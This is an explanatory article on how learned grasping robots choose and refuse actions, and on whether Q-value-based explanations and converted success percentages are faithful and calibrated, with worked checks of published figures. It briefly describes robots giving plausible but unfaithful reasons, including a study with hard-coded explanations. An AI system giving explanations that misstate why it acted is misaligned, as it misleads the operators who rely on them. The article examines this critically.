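# Explaining learned robot grasping and refusal decisions: readability and faithfulness

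## What does a learned grasping robot decide, and what would explain it?

Robotic grasping means picking up an object with a mechanical hand and keeping hold of it. *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes one common approach, in which engineers compute grasps in advance from three-dimensional models of known objects. The robot then matches the object in front of it to a model and looks up a grasp. A learned system instead uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) are set by training on many examples or attempts. The network turns a camera image into numbers, and a short piece of ordinary code uses those numbers to move the robot or keep it still.

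The operator, the person who instructs the robot or works beside it, sees only the movement. Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's on Your Mind, NICO?* that most methods for explaining neural networks serve experts who want to inspect their own models. But the people who share a table with a robot are often not experts. According to Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) in *Explainable robotic systems*, the questions that matter most to these people are "why?" and "why not?"

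### An invented example: the mug on the table

The following case is invented, numbers included. An operator asks a robot arm to hand over a mug from a cluttered table. A bowl leans against the mug, and a peach lies next to it. The software goes through four steps:

1. A camera above the table takes a picture that records colour and depth.
2. A detector, which is a neural network that finds objects in images, draws a box around each object and attaches a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The box around the mug gets 0.82.
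3. A second network computes a number for each movement the arm could make next. Closing the gripper on the rim of the mug gets 0.70. Pushing the bowl aside first gets 0.81.
4. A rule compares the numbers. If the confidence for the mug is below 0.5, or if no movement reaches 0.3, the arm stays still and the robot declines the request. Otherwise the arm carries out the movement with the highest number.

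The arm pushes the bowl away, the camera takes a new picture, and the arm grasps the mug. The next day, a dishcloth hangs over half of the mug. The detector's confidence is 0.46, and the arm does not move. The operator can see the mug and asks why the arm didn't pick it up.

Real systems compare far more than two movements. Zeng and colleagues built one to clear cluttered objects off a table, both in simulation and with a real arm. Software converts the camera picture into a height map of 224 by 224 pixels, each covering a column of space 2 millimetres wide, and rotates the map into 16 orientations. In each orientation, one network scores a push at every pixel and another scores a grasp. The networks compute all 1,605,632 scores in about two and a half seconds, and the arm carries out the movement with the highest score.

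This rule gives the robot no way to decline, because one of the 1.6 million numbers is always the highest, however low it is. In their tests, the researchers ended a run when more than ten actions in a row had changed nothing on the table. The refusal in the mug example comes from thresholds that an engineer has added, although a robot can also refuse in other ways.

### Where the numbers come from

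The numbers 0.70 and 0.81 are Q-values, which are used in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. The learner, or agent, is in a state, which for a grasping arm is roughly what the camera shows and where the gripper is. It takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a single number that rates the immediate outcome. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole task.

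The designers choose the reward. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained real arms to pick objects out of a bin. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for every step before the end. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and 0.5 for any push that visibly changed the scene.

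Most designs also make later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Cruz and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. Zeng and colleagues used 0.5, which reduces the same reward to 0.25.

The Q-value puts these pieces together. It is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

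Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose that the mug robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting the mug and 0 otherwise, that γ is 0.9, and that a failed grasp ends the attempt. If a grasp at the rim would succeed 70% of the time, its Q-value is 0.70. If a push always frees the mug, and the grasp after it would succeed 90% of the time, the push has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. Only the grasp's Q-value happens to equal a chance of success, though both values are on the same scale, and a different reward would change both.

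The agent does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning, a widely used method, it corrects its estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between a better-informed estimate and the old one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state *s′*. The learning rate α sets how much of the difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose the estimate for a push is 0.50. The arm pushes, receives no reward, and reaches a state where the best grasp has a value of 0.90, which is 0.81 after discounting. The difference is 0.31, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.531. The value of a push therefore depends on the value of the grasp that follows it, which in turn depends on what came after earlier grasps.

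For a small problem, the estimates fit in a table. One of the simulated robots that Cruz and colleagues trained moves between six rooms with three possible actions in each, so its table has eighteen values. There are far too many possible camera images for a table, so a network has to approximate the values. The network in *QT-Opt* has 1.2 million parameters. The value of 0.81 for the push was learned in training, and no line of the program contains a reason for it.

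### One network or several

The mug robot is modular. One network finds objects, another scores movements, and an engineer can read what passes between them. Kerzel and colleagues used such a detector on NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot, and had to pair it with a separate module for moving the arm. An end-to-end system goes from image to action in one learned stage. The same group also trained a small network of this type, which converts an image of a table into six numbers, one for each joint of NICO's arm. It produces no bounding boxes or object names, so an explanation can't cite how confident the network was that it saw a mug.

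A single end-to-end network can be trained on labelled examples or by reinforcement. The joint network learned from 400 synthetic images, each labelled with a joint position that would grasp the object, which a solver had computed beforehand. Training reduced the difference between the network's output and the label. It involved no reward, and the network estimates neither reward nor success. *QT-Opt* is also end-to-end, but it learned by reinforcement from 580,000 grasp attempts on seven real arms, and it assigns a Q-value to every action it considers. An operator could use those values to see how good the system estimated one action to be compared with another. The joint network can't provide this comparison because it outputs one arm position without evaluating alternatives.

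Vision-language-action models are large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. Developers typically train them on demonstrations. These models too may lack a built-in estimate of success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Zollo and Zemel (2025), and *VLAConf* (2026) are attempts to supply one. *VLAConf* computes its estimate from the model's internal features.

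### The score and the rule

Each decision the mug robot makes depends on a score, which a network computes from the image, and a rule, which is the code that acts on the score. On the day of the dishcloth, the score was 0.46 and the rule was to stay still below 0.5. The refusal depended on both, because with a threshold of 0.4 the detector would have accepted the mug, given the same image and network.

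An explanation can therefore describe the rule correctly without explaining the score. "I left the mug because my confidence was 0.46 and I need 0.5" is accurate, but the operator still does not know whether the dishcloth, the light, or the bowl lowered the confidence.

Kerzel and colleagues ran into this limit with NICO. When two detections overlapped by more than 85 percent, their software kept the one with the higher confidence, and it could report that it had found a lemon with confidence 0.77 that coincided with a peach at 0.93. This report accurately explains how the lemon was discarded, but not why the network gave the peach a higher confidence, and the researchers write that the method gives no insight into the detector. They still see a use for it, because someone who notices that the robot keeps confusing two objects can replace one of them.

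The gap is wider for a Q-value. "I pushed the bowl because that had the highest Q-value" could be given as the reason for every action such a robot takes, so it does not distinguish this action from any other. It also may not be strictly true. *QT-Opt* scores 64 possible movements, fits a bell curve to the best 6, and scores another 64 drawn from that curve. This usually finds a good movement, but not necessarily the highest-scoring one. The navigating robots in the experiments by Cruz and colleagues chose actions at random during training, with higher-valued actions more likely, so they occasionally took an action that did not have the highest value.

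Explaining the score requires looking inside the network. Kerzel and colleagues tried this on the joint network using Grad-CAM, which produces a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the image that most influenced an output. For the first shoulder joint, the map highlighted the red and blue object that the arm should grasp, but also an irrelevant red ball. An expert can conclude that the network never learned to ignore clutter and that the ball might interfere with a grasp. The researchers concede that a layperson may not see this in the picture. The map also covers only one of the six joints.

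### Faithfulness, plausibility, readability and calibration

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the decision. If the dishcloth lowered the confidence to 0.46, a faithful explanation points to the dishcloth rather than the peach. This definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language software and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and leaves something out, so there will always be inputs on which the two don't match. A reasonable standard is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

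Plausibility is how far an explanation convinces a person. An operator might believe that the arm left the mug alone because the mug was too hot, even if the robot cannot sense heat. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be run on the model.

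Readability is how well the intended person can understand an explanation and use it correctly. "I cannot see enough of the mug" is readable because the operator knows to lift the cloth. Some writers include readability in plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) counts an explanation as plausible if it appears coherent and understandable to people. For robots, it is useful to separate the two because an operator can understand a reason without believing it.

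Calibration is a property of the score and not of the explanation. It is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. If the mug detector is well calibrated, then out of every hundred objects that it labels "mug" with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty are mugs. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) puts the condition for perfect calibration as

P( Y = yᵢ | f(X) = p ) = pᵢ

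that is, among all inputs for which the network *f* gives the probabilities *p*, class *i* is the right answer in a share pᵢ of cases. Networks do not meet this condition by default. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image and text classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, and Zollo and Zemel observed miscalibration in vision-language-action models as well. It also matters what the confidence is about. A calibrated 0.82 for "this is a mug" is not an 82 percent chance of picking the mug up.

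A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others. In experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which did not involve robots, some ways of training a model made its explanations more plausible but improved their faithfulness less consistently. Another made the model less dependent on misleading cues but could make its explanations less faithful. The paper also cautions that a more faithful explanation does not show that the model relies on the right evidence. This applies to robots too. If the detector recognised mugs by the coaster underneath, a faithful explanation would point to the coaster.

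Suppose that in the dishcloth example the robot says, "I left the mug because I might have knocked over the bowl." This explanation is readable but unfaithful. The operator finds it sensible and moves the bowl, but the cloth is still there, the confidence is still too low, and the arm refuses again. Kerzel and colleagues report a study in which a robot was designed to give reasons of this type. Two virtual NICO robots played a board game, both steered by Q-values, and one gave reasons that came from hard-coded rules rather than its network. The 92 people whose data the researchers analysed rated the explaining robot as more human-like. Unfaithful reasons do little harm in a board game, but Jacovi and Goldberg write that when a judge relies on software that predicts reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all.

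At the other extreme, the robot could print every pixel of the picture and every parameter of the detector, together with the arithmetic that leads to 0.46. This explanation would be as faithful as possible, but no operator could use it. A single number can be just as unreadable. Cruz and colleagues would rather have a robot explain a left turn by saying that going left has a 73.6 percent chance of reaching the goal than by saying that the Q-value of "left" is −0.181. The rule may well have acted on the Q-value, but that number is meaningless to someone who doesn't know the reward scale. Anyone can understand the percentage, though its faithfulness depends on how the robot obtained it.

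## Why is a Q-value hard for an operator to read?

Even an operator who knows the reward scale can't always tell from a Q-value how likely the robot is to succeed. The value also depends on how long the task takes and on small penalties that engineers add to improve training. In addition, the network that estimates Q-values tends to overestimate the highest ones.

### One grasp, three Q-values

Take a grasp that succeeds 80% of the time. Its Q-value depends on the rewards that the designers chose:

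| Reward design | Calculation | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 for success, −5 for failure | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) | 7.00 |
| 1 for success at the third step, −0.05 for each of three steps, γ = 0.9 | 0.9² × 0.8 − 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9²) | 0.51 |

In the first two rows, the Q-value is a weighted average of the rewards for success and failure. If *p* is the chance of success, the second design gives Q = 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5. A Q-value of 0 means a one-in-three chance of success, and any grasp with a lower chance has a negative value. An operator who knows both rewards can still solve for *p*.

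In the third row, the arm needs three steps whether or not the grasp works. Two steps of delay reduce the reward of 1 to 0.81, and an 80% chance of 0.81 is worth 0.648. The three step costs, discounted in the same way, are 0.05, 0.045 and 0.0405. Subtracting their total of 0.1355 leaves a Q-value of 0.5125. An operator who read this as a success rate would think the grasp works about half the time, when it works 80% of the time. The operator couldn't work out the 80% from the Q-value without knowing how many steps the arm needs.

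### Delay looks like risk

With a discount factor of 0.9, a grasp that is certain to succeed three steps from now has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, the same as a grasp with a 73% chance of succeeding immediately. This is convenient for choosing actions, because designers usually want a fast robot, but an operator watching the arm reach for a glass would treat the two cases very differently.

In a small test by Cruz and colleagues, a real robot had to find a table three moves away. They report a Q-value of 0.744 for the first move and 1 for the last. Most of this gap comes from distance, because a reward of 1 that is two steps further away can contribute at most 0.81 to the Q-value.

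Some recent work on robot policies builds time into the score even more directly. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) examines whether vision-language-action models contain information about eventual success. It sets the target for each moment of a successful recording to 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps left, and the target for each moment of a failed recording to 0. The first moment of a successful 100-step recording therefore gets 0.37, although the robot went on to complete the task. The paper calls this target "value-like" and distinguishes it from a true value function.

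In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), the scale runs in the opposite direction. The basic version gives a finished task a value of −1, and the value *V* rises towards 1 as the goal gets further away. The number of steps left is log_γ((1 − V)/2). If γ were 0.9, a robot one step from finishing would have a value of −0.8, and an operator who assumed that higher is better would think it was far from finishing. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a value between 0 and 1 to represent progress through the task. A robot at 0.9 has nearly finished, but it might still be about to drop the object.

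### Rewards that help the robot learn

Designers choose rewards that produce a capable robot, but these rewards often make its Q-values harder to read. Kalashnikov and colleagues compared several designs on real arms that received only the camera image. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no step penalty, 53% of grasps succeeded. Lowering the factor to 0.7 to encourage faster grasps cut the success rate to 28%. Keeping the factor at 0.9 and subtracting 0.05 per step raised the success rate from 53% to 63%, but it also moved the Q-values further from the chance of success.

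Other designs add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for things that usually go along with success. Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, trained a simulated gripper with the reward

r = r_lift + 0.3·r_contact + 0.4·r_surface + r_graspnet

The first term is the height of the lift as a fraction of 5 cm. The others reward fingers that cover the object, contacts close to its surface, and similarity to a good grasp proposed by another network. A grasp that raises the object by only 2.5 cm receives half the lifting reward plus whatever the other terms add, yet the researchers count it as a failure. An accurate estimate of this reward could be fairly high for a grasp that almost never succeeds.

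### Only the order counts

The mug robot pushed the bowl because 0.81 is more than 0.70. If an engineer added 5 to both numbers or multiplied both by 100, the arm would still push the bowl, and someone who only watched the robot would never notice the change.

A Q-value can change while the robot's choice stays the same, as it did for the simulated sorting arm that Cruz and colleagues trained. The arm moves six objects from a central table to two side tables. It receives a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so a flawless run totals 3. A wrongly sorted object gives a reward of -1 and ends the attempt, and every step after the eighteenth gives -0.01. From the starting position, "grab object" was the action with the highest Q-value throughout 300 training episodes. That Q-value, averaged over ten training runs, moved between 0.25 and 0.45, so an operator who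 asked about the same choice at two points in training could have received quite different numbers.

The scale of these numbers is also unclear. The researchers write that the network's four outputs pass through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Even with discounting, a flawless run in which the arm sorts one object every three steps would have a value of about 1.1, which is more than a softmax can output. Four equally good actions would each get 0.25. The reported 0.45 may therefore be closer to a share of preference among the four actions than to an amount of reward.

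The level matters once an engineer adds a threshold, such as the 0.3 below which the mug robot declines to move. Unni Krishnan and colleagues describe a case involving Contact-GraspNet, the network that supplied the starting grasps for their gripper. Its score is a confidence, not a Q-value, but it poses the same problem. The network takes a point cloud, a set of points that a depth camera measures on an object's surface. It ranks possible grasps by how plausible they look, based on labels for static shapes. The score doesn't account for the object's weight, its friction, or what happens as the fingers close.

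In simulated trials with objects that were new to the system and started out flat, Contact-GraspNet's top-ranked grasp lifted the object 55.1% of the time. After reinforcement learning with the reward above, the gripper succeeded in 83.1% of trials. The exact gap is uncertain because a second run of Contact-GraspNet, from another camera viewpoint, reached 64.0%.

This version of Contact-GraspNet can't give any grasp a confidence above 0.294. Its last layer multiplies 128 non-negative numbers by negative weights and adds −0.877, so the result is at most −0.877. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns −0.877 into 0.294. For 25 practice objects, the best grasp scored exactly 0.294, and the gripper lifted them in 44 of 51 trials when they started flat and in 32 of 51 when they started tilted. An operator who saw only the score would probably take it for a poor chance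 of success.

Raising the added constant to 1.623 would raise the ceiling to 0.84 without changing the ranking of the points. But about 2.6 times as many points would pass the software's fixed threshold of 0.15. When the researchers tested this change, seven objects that previously had no acceptable grasp received one. The gripper did no better on them, lifting them in 4 of 14 flat trials both before and after the change.

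### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose that two grasps each have a true Q-value of 0.8, and that the network's noisy estimate of each is either 0.7 or 0.9, independently and with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.9 in three of the four possible combinations, so it averages 0.85. Picking the maximum therefore favours actions that the network overrates.

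van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, credit Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with the first investigation of this effect in Q-learning. Thrun and Schwartz considered *m* actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all the actions are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. Q-learning discounts this maximum before using it to correct an earlier estimate, so the corrected estimate aims too high by up to

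γ·ε·(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the formula gives 0.03 for two actions and 0.087 for 64, the number of movements that *QT-Opt* scores in one round. It is only a rough guide for an arm, because the errors for two similar movements are unlikely to be independent. But van Hasselt and colleagues proved that the bias can arise without independence. If all actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero but aren't all zero, the highest estimate must be above the true value.

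The error also spreads to earlier actions, so if the mug robot overrates the grasp, it overrates the push before it as well. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, so they can also change how the robot ranks its actions. If every value rose by the same amount, the robot would behave as before and only the operator would be misled.

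The clearest measurements of overestimation come from Atari video games, not robots. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a deep Q-learning network's estimates with the discounted reward that its final policy actually collected. The estimates ended up consistently too high in all six games they plotted, and extremely so in two. To reduce this, they had one network select the best action and a delayed copy supply its value, so that the same error is less likely to affect both. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that some overestimation persists because the copy resembles the original. They trained two sets of values that correct each other, which reduced overestimation further and gave better results in 47 of 57 games.

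*QT-Opt* uses the lower of the estimates from two delayed copies of its Q-network. On real arms, this raised grasp success to 81%, from 63% for a version that did not take the lower value. Taking the minimum of two noisy estimates introduces its own downward bias, so without measurement it is hard to know whether the resulting Q-value is too high or too low.

When an operator asks why the arm did something, the robot reports the estimated value of the action it chose. It chose that action because the estimate was the highest, so the operator hears the estimates that are most likely to be inflated.

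### When a Q-value is a probability

There are conditions under which a Q-value is exactly a chance of success. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, set them out for VINE, a vision-language-action model with a planner that scores subgoals such as "pick up spoon". The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, there is no discounting, and the attempt ends at the first success or irrecoverable failure. Each attempt then earns either 1 or 0 in total. The average of a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise is *p*, so

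V(n) = P( the goal comes before failure | n )

where *n* is the planner's description of the current situation. The same reasoning applies to a Q-value, which becomes the chance of success if the robot takes a given action and then follows its policy.

Reading a Q-value as a probability of success depends on the attempt ending at the first success. Zeng and colleagues' table-clearing robot carries on after each grasp, so with their discount factor of 0.5, a long run of successful grasps has a value close to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which can't be a probability.

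*QT-Opt* came fairly close in 2018. Apart from the step penalty, its reward is the required 1 or 0, an attempt lasts at most 20 steps, and a sigmoid at the network's output keeps every Q-value between 0 and 1. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the training as "optimizing the grasp success probability". But the sigmoid guarantees only the range, and the discount factor of 0.9 and the step penalty still lower the values. Since the penalty applies only to steps before the last, the three-step grasp from the table would have a Q-value of 0.648 − 0.095, or about 0.55. A grasp that was certain to succeed on the twelfth step would have a Q-value of about −0.03, which the sigmoid cannot produce, although the researchers report that values outside the range did not occur in practice.

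Some newer systems are designed to estimate a probability. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) defines the reward at each step as the probability of eventual success, given what the robot has observed so far. The training data contain only a label of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt, and the learning method passes this information back to earlier steps. An operator could read such a reward directly, but a Q-value that added up several of these rewards would no longer be a probability.

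Even with a suitable reward, the network's output is an estimate. VINE learned from recordings of people steering the robot remotely, so its scores may be off where the robot behaves differently from those people. The labels can also be wrong. *QT-Opt* detected success by comparing pictures of the bin before and after the gripper dropped its object back in. When Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 recorded failures of their best model, they found that 3 were successful grasps. In other failures, the arm lifted a soft toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the attempt, and the toy slipped out as the arm rose further. An operator who had seen the toy leave the bin might have counted that as a success.

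## Can a Q-value be turned into a chance of success?

Most robots that choose by Q-value don't meet the conditions under which a Q-value is a probability. Cruz and colleagues propose three ways to give the operator a percentage anyway. The robot can count how often an action led to success, learn a chance of success alongside the Q-value, or convert the Q-value with a formula. The formula needs the fewest computing resources, and several later projects use it, but its result is generally not a chance of success.

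### Counting past successes

The memory-based method keeps two counters for every combination of state and action. The first, Tt, goes up by one whenever the robot takes that action in that state. The robot also keeps a list of everything it has done in the current attempt. If the attempt reaches the goal, the second counter, Ts, goes up by one for each entry on the list. The estimated chance of success is

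P = Ts / Tt

If a robot has turned left in a certain room 40 times and reached the goal after 30 of those turns, the estimated chance of success for turning left there is 75%.

Because this number comes from recorded outcomes, Cruz and colleagues consider it the most accurate of the three and use it as their baseline. But the count covers all of training, including the early attempts. If an arm failed in its first 50 attempts at a grasp and succeeded in the next 50, the count gives 50%, although the arm may now succeed every time.

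The estimated chance of success also depends on how much the robot experimented. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, used the count for a simulated spaceship on a grid of 100 squares. The ship had to get past black holes, collect a shield and reach a wormhole. The researchers computed a chance of success for each stage and for the whole task, so the ship could explain a move in terms of the next stage or the final goal. But they trained it with an exploration rate of 0.7, which normally means that 70% of the moves are random. If so, the percentages describe a ship that mostly moves at random, and it could do much better by following what it had learned.

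Counting also requires states that recur. A robot enters the same room many times, but two camera images are almost never identical, so most counts for a camera-guided arm would stay at 1.

### Learning a second table

The learning-based method keeps a second table next to the Q-values, with an estimated chance of success for each state and action. The robot corrects it after every step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α·[ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

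Here φ is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise, and *a′* is the robot's next action. Cruz and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.3, so an estimate of 0.50 for the last action of a task rises to 0.65 after a success and falls to 0.35 after a failure. For an earlier action, the estimate shifts towards the estimate for the next action.

This is the usual way to learn a Q-value, with φ as the only reward and no discounting, so the result is a probability. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitating successful attempts, defines the Q-value this way.

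The designers can keep whatever penalties and shaping rewards help the robot learn, since these affect only the Q-values. But the robot needs a second table or, if it works from images, a second network.

### Converting the Q-value with a formula

The introspection-based method needs no extra memory. It assumes that the robot receives its whole reward *R* at the end of the task. If the robot is *n* steps away from that reward, its Q-value is roughly R·γⁿ, so *n* can be recovered as log_γ(Q/R). Cruz and colleagues then rescale *n* to get

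P = (1 − σ)·[ ½·log₁₀(Q/R) + 1 ]

and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The factor (1 − σ) is for environments in which moves sometimes go astray. If moves always work as intended, σ is 0 and the factor disappears.

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a robot that moves through rooms to reach a table. Turning right has a Q-value of 0.621, and *R* is 1. The base-10 logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897. The robot can therefore say that turning right "has an 89.7% probability of reaching the table".

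The weak point is the step from *n* to *P*, because the derivation contains no argument for converting a distance into a probability. Cruz and colleagues chose the base of 10, the ½ and the 1 so that the curve would resemble the results of the other two methods and stay in a plausible range.

The factor for random moves is also questionable. It applies once, however many moves are left, and it limits every estimate to 90% when σ is 0.1. If a robot learned its Q-values in an environment with random moves, those values are already lower because of them, so the formula counts the randomness twice.

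### Three test tasks

Cruz and colleagues tested the methods in simulation. In the first task, a robot starts in one room and can reach a table by either of two symmetrical routes. Each of the four rooms in between has an exit that ends the attempt with a reward of −1. The second task uses the same rooms but sets σ to 0.1, so a move may end in a room other than the intended one. The third is the sorting-arm task from the previous section.

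For each version of the rooms, they trained 20 robots and compared the estimates for the three possible first moves with the count, over 300 attempts. As a control, they also compared the count with a copy of itself to which they had added 20% noise. The mean squared errors were as follows, with a range across the three moves:

| Estimate | Moves always work | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.0065 to 0.0095 | 0.0045 to 0.0068 |
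| Success table | 0.0110 to 0.0178 | 0.0153 to 0.0171 |
| Count with added noise | 0.0187 to 0.0245 | 0.0166 to 0.0271 |

The square roots of the errors show that the formula was typically 7 to 10 percentage points away from the count, and the success table 10 to 13. With random moves, the success table's error for turning right was slightly larger than the control's (0.0171 against 0.0166).

The researchers also report high correlations between the three methods and lower ones for the noisy copy. But all these estimates start low and climb as the robot learns, so a high correlation is easy to get. A constant error also doesn't lower the correlation, so an estimate that was always 20 points too high would correlate perfectly with the truth.

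By these figures, the formula does better than the success table, but its constants were chosen to fit, and the count is a doubtful standard because it gives early failures as much weight as later attempts. With random moves, the success table gave somewhat higher chances than the count. For turning right in the first room on the left-hand route, it gave 93.75%, while the count gave 86.91% and the formula 85.93%. Cruz and colleagues attribute the higher values to the success table's lack of discounting, but the count doesn't discount either. A likelier reason is that the success table gives more weight to recent attempts and so reflected the robot's progress sooner. A fresh series of attempts by the trained robots could have shown which estimate was better calibrated, but the paper doesn't report one.

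The methods' estimates differed more for a bad move, turning left in the same room, which leads out through the exit. The chance of success was 4.76% by the count, 14.60% by the success table and 22.67% by the formula. The formula's figure is lower than expected, since the reported Q-value of 0.1202 would give 48.6%. This is probably because the 22.67% and the Q-value are both averages over 20 robots, and the formula gives 0% for any robot with a negative Q-value.

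Percentages from the middle of training can also mislead. After 50 attempts without random moves, the count-based chance of success was 70% for starting to the right and 48% for starting to the left. The two routes are equally good, so the gap reflects only which one the robots had practised. In the version with random moves, the figures were 51% for right and 69% for left. An operator given these figures might wrongly conclude that one of the routes was dangerous.

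For the sorting arm, Cruz and colleagues used only the formula. The arm's camera images don't fit into a table, and the team didn't train a second network. They report a 59% chance of sorting all the objects if the arm starts by grabbing one and a 38% chance if it first moves left, but they had no other estimate to compare these numbers with.

### Do the published percentages follow from the formula?

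Cruz, Young and colleagues print three pairs of Q-values and percentages for the sorting arm's first action. A flawless run earns a total reward of 3, so *R* should be 3. Solving the formula for *R* shows what value each pair implies:

| Action | Q-value | Published percentage | Formula with R = 3 | R implied by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab object | 0.465 | 60.8% | 59.5% | 2.83 |
| Move left | 0.161 | 38.4% | 36.5% | 2.75 |
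| Move right | 0.237 | 55.1% | 44.9% | 1.87 |

*R* = 3 nearly fits the pairs for grabbing and moving left, but not the pair for moving right. No other *R* would fix this, because *R* cancels out when one percentage is subtracted from another. Grabbing should be 14.6 percentage points ahead of moving right, but the published gap is 5.7.

Averaging over several training runs can't explain these differences. Because the logarithm flattens out as the Q-value rises, converting each run's Q-value and then averaging the results would give a lower percentage than converting the average Q-value. All three published percentages are higher. The researchers may have smoothed the Q-values and percentages separately or taken them from different points in training.

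The percentages for Nao, a small humanoid that the same group used in a real-world test, have a similar discrepancy. For its first move towards a table, which has a Q-value of 0.744, the published chance of success is 95.8%, but the formula gives 93.6%. Even the highest possible Q-value for a move this far from the table, 0.81, gives only 95.4%. An error of two points would hardly mislead anyone, but it shows that the operator has no way of checking where the percentage came from.

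### Testing the formula on known chances

The formula is easiest to check in cases where the true chance of success is known. The algebra here does not come from Cruz and colleagues.

Take a task in which every action works, with the reward *n* steps after the current action. Then Q = R·γⁿ, and with σ at 0 the formula becomes

P = 1 + (n/2)·log₁₀ γ

Since log₁₀ γ is negative, the result falls in a straight line as *n* increases, although the true chance of success is always 100%:

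| Steps to the reward (n) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 77.1% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 54.2% | 95.6% |

With γ at 0.9, each further step lowers the Q-value by 2.3 points. Two arms with different discount factors could make the same flawless movements, yet their Q-values, if read as chances of success, would be 54% for one and 96% for the other.

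Now take a task with a single step, which pays *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The Q-value is p·R, so the formula gives

P = 1 + ½·log₁₀ p

The formula turns a true chance of 50% into 85%, 20% into 65%, and 10% into 50%. It overstates any chance between about 1% and 100%, by as much as 45 percentage points when the true chance is around 22%. No further conversion was needed in this case, because Q/R is already the chance of success.

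A penalty for failure also changes the result. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, as in the room task, a single step with a chance of success p has a Q-value of 2p − 1. If the true chance is 50%, the Q-value is 0, which has no logarithm, so the robot would report 0%. If the true chance is 75%, the Q-value is 0.5 and the robot would report 85%.

Discounting can give a certain but delayed grasp the same Q-value as a risky but immediate one. Any formula that uses only the Q-value must then give both grasps the same chance of success. A correct conversion would need more information, such as the number of steps left.

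### A faithful order with the wrong reason

As long as the Q-value is between 1% and 100% of *R*, a higher Q-value always gives a higher percentage. If a robot reports 61% for grabbing and 38% for moving left, grabbing did have the higher Q-value. The robot chose by comparing these values, so the explanation is faithful to this extent.

The reason the robot gives can still be wrong. Suppose it can grab a mug from a pile immediately, which works 80% of the time, or clear the pile first, which takes ten more steps and always works. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1, grabbing immediately has a Q-value of 0.80 and clearing first has 0.35, so the robot grabs immediately. The formula turns these values into 95% and 77%, so the robot would tell the operator that it grabbed immediately because that was more likely to succeed. Grabbing immediately was actually less likely to succeed, and the robot chose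 it because it was faster.

The percentages are also poorly calibrated. Of a hundred snatches given a 95% chance of success, about 80 would succeed. An operator who relied on that number to decide when to keep a hand near the mug would see about four times as many failures as expected.

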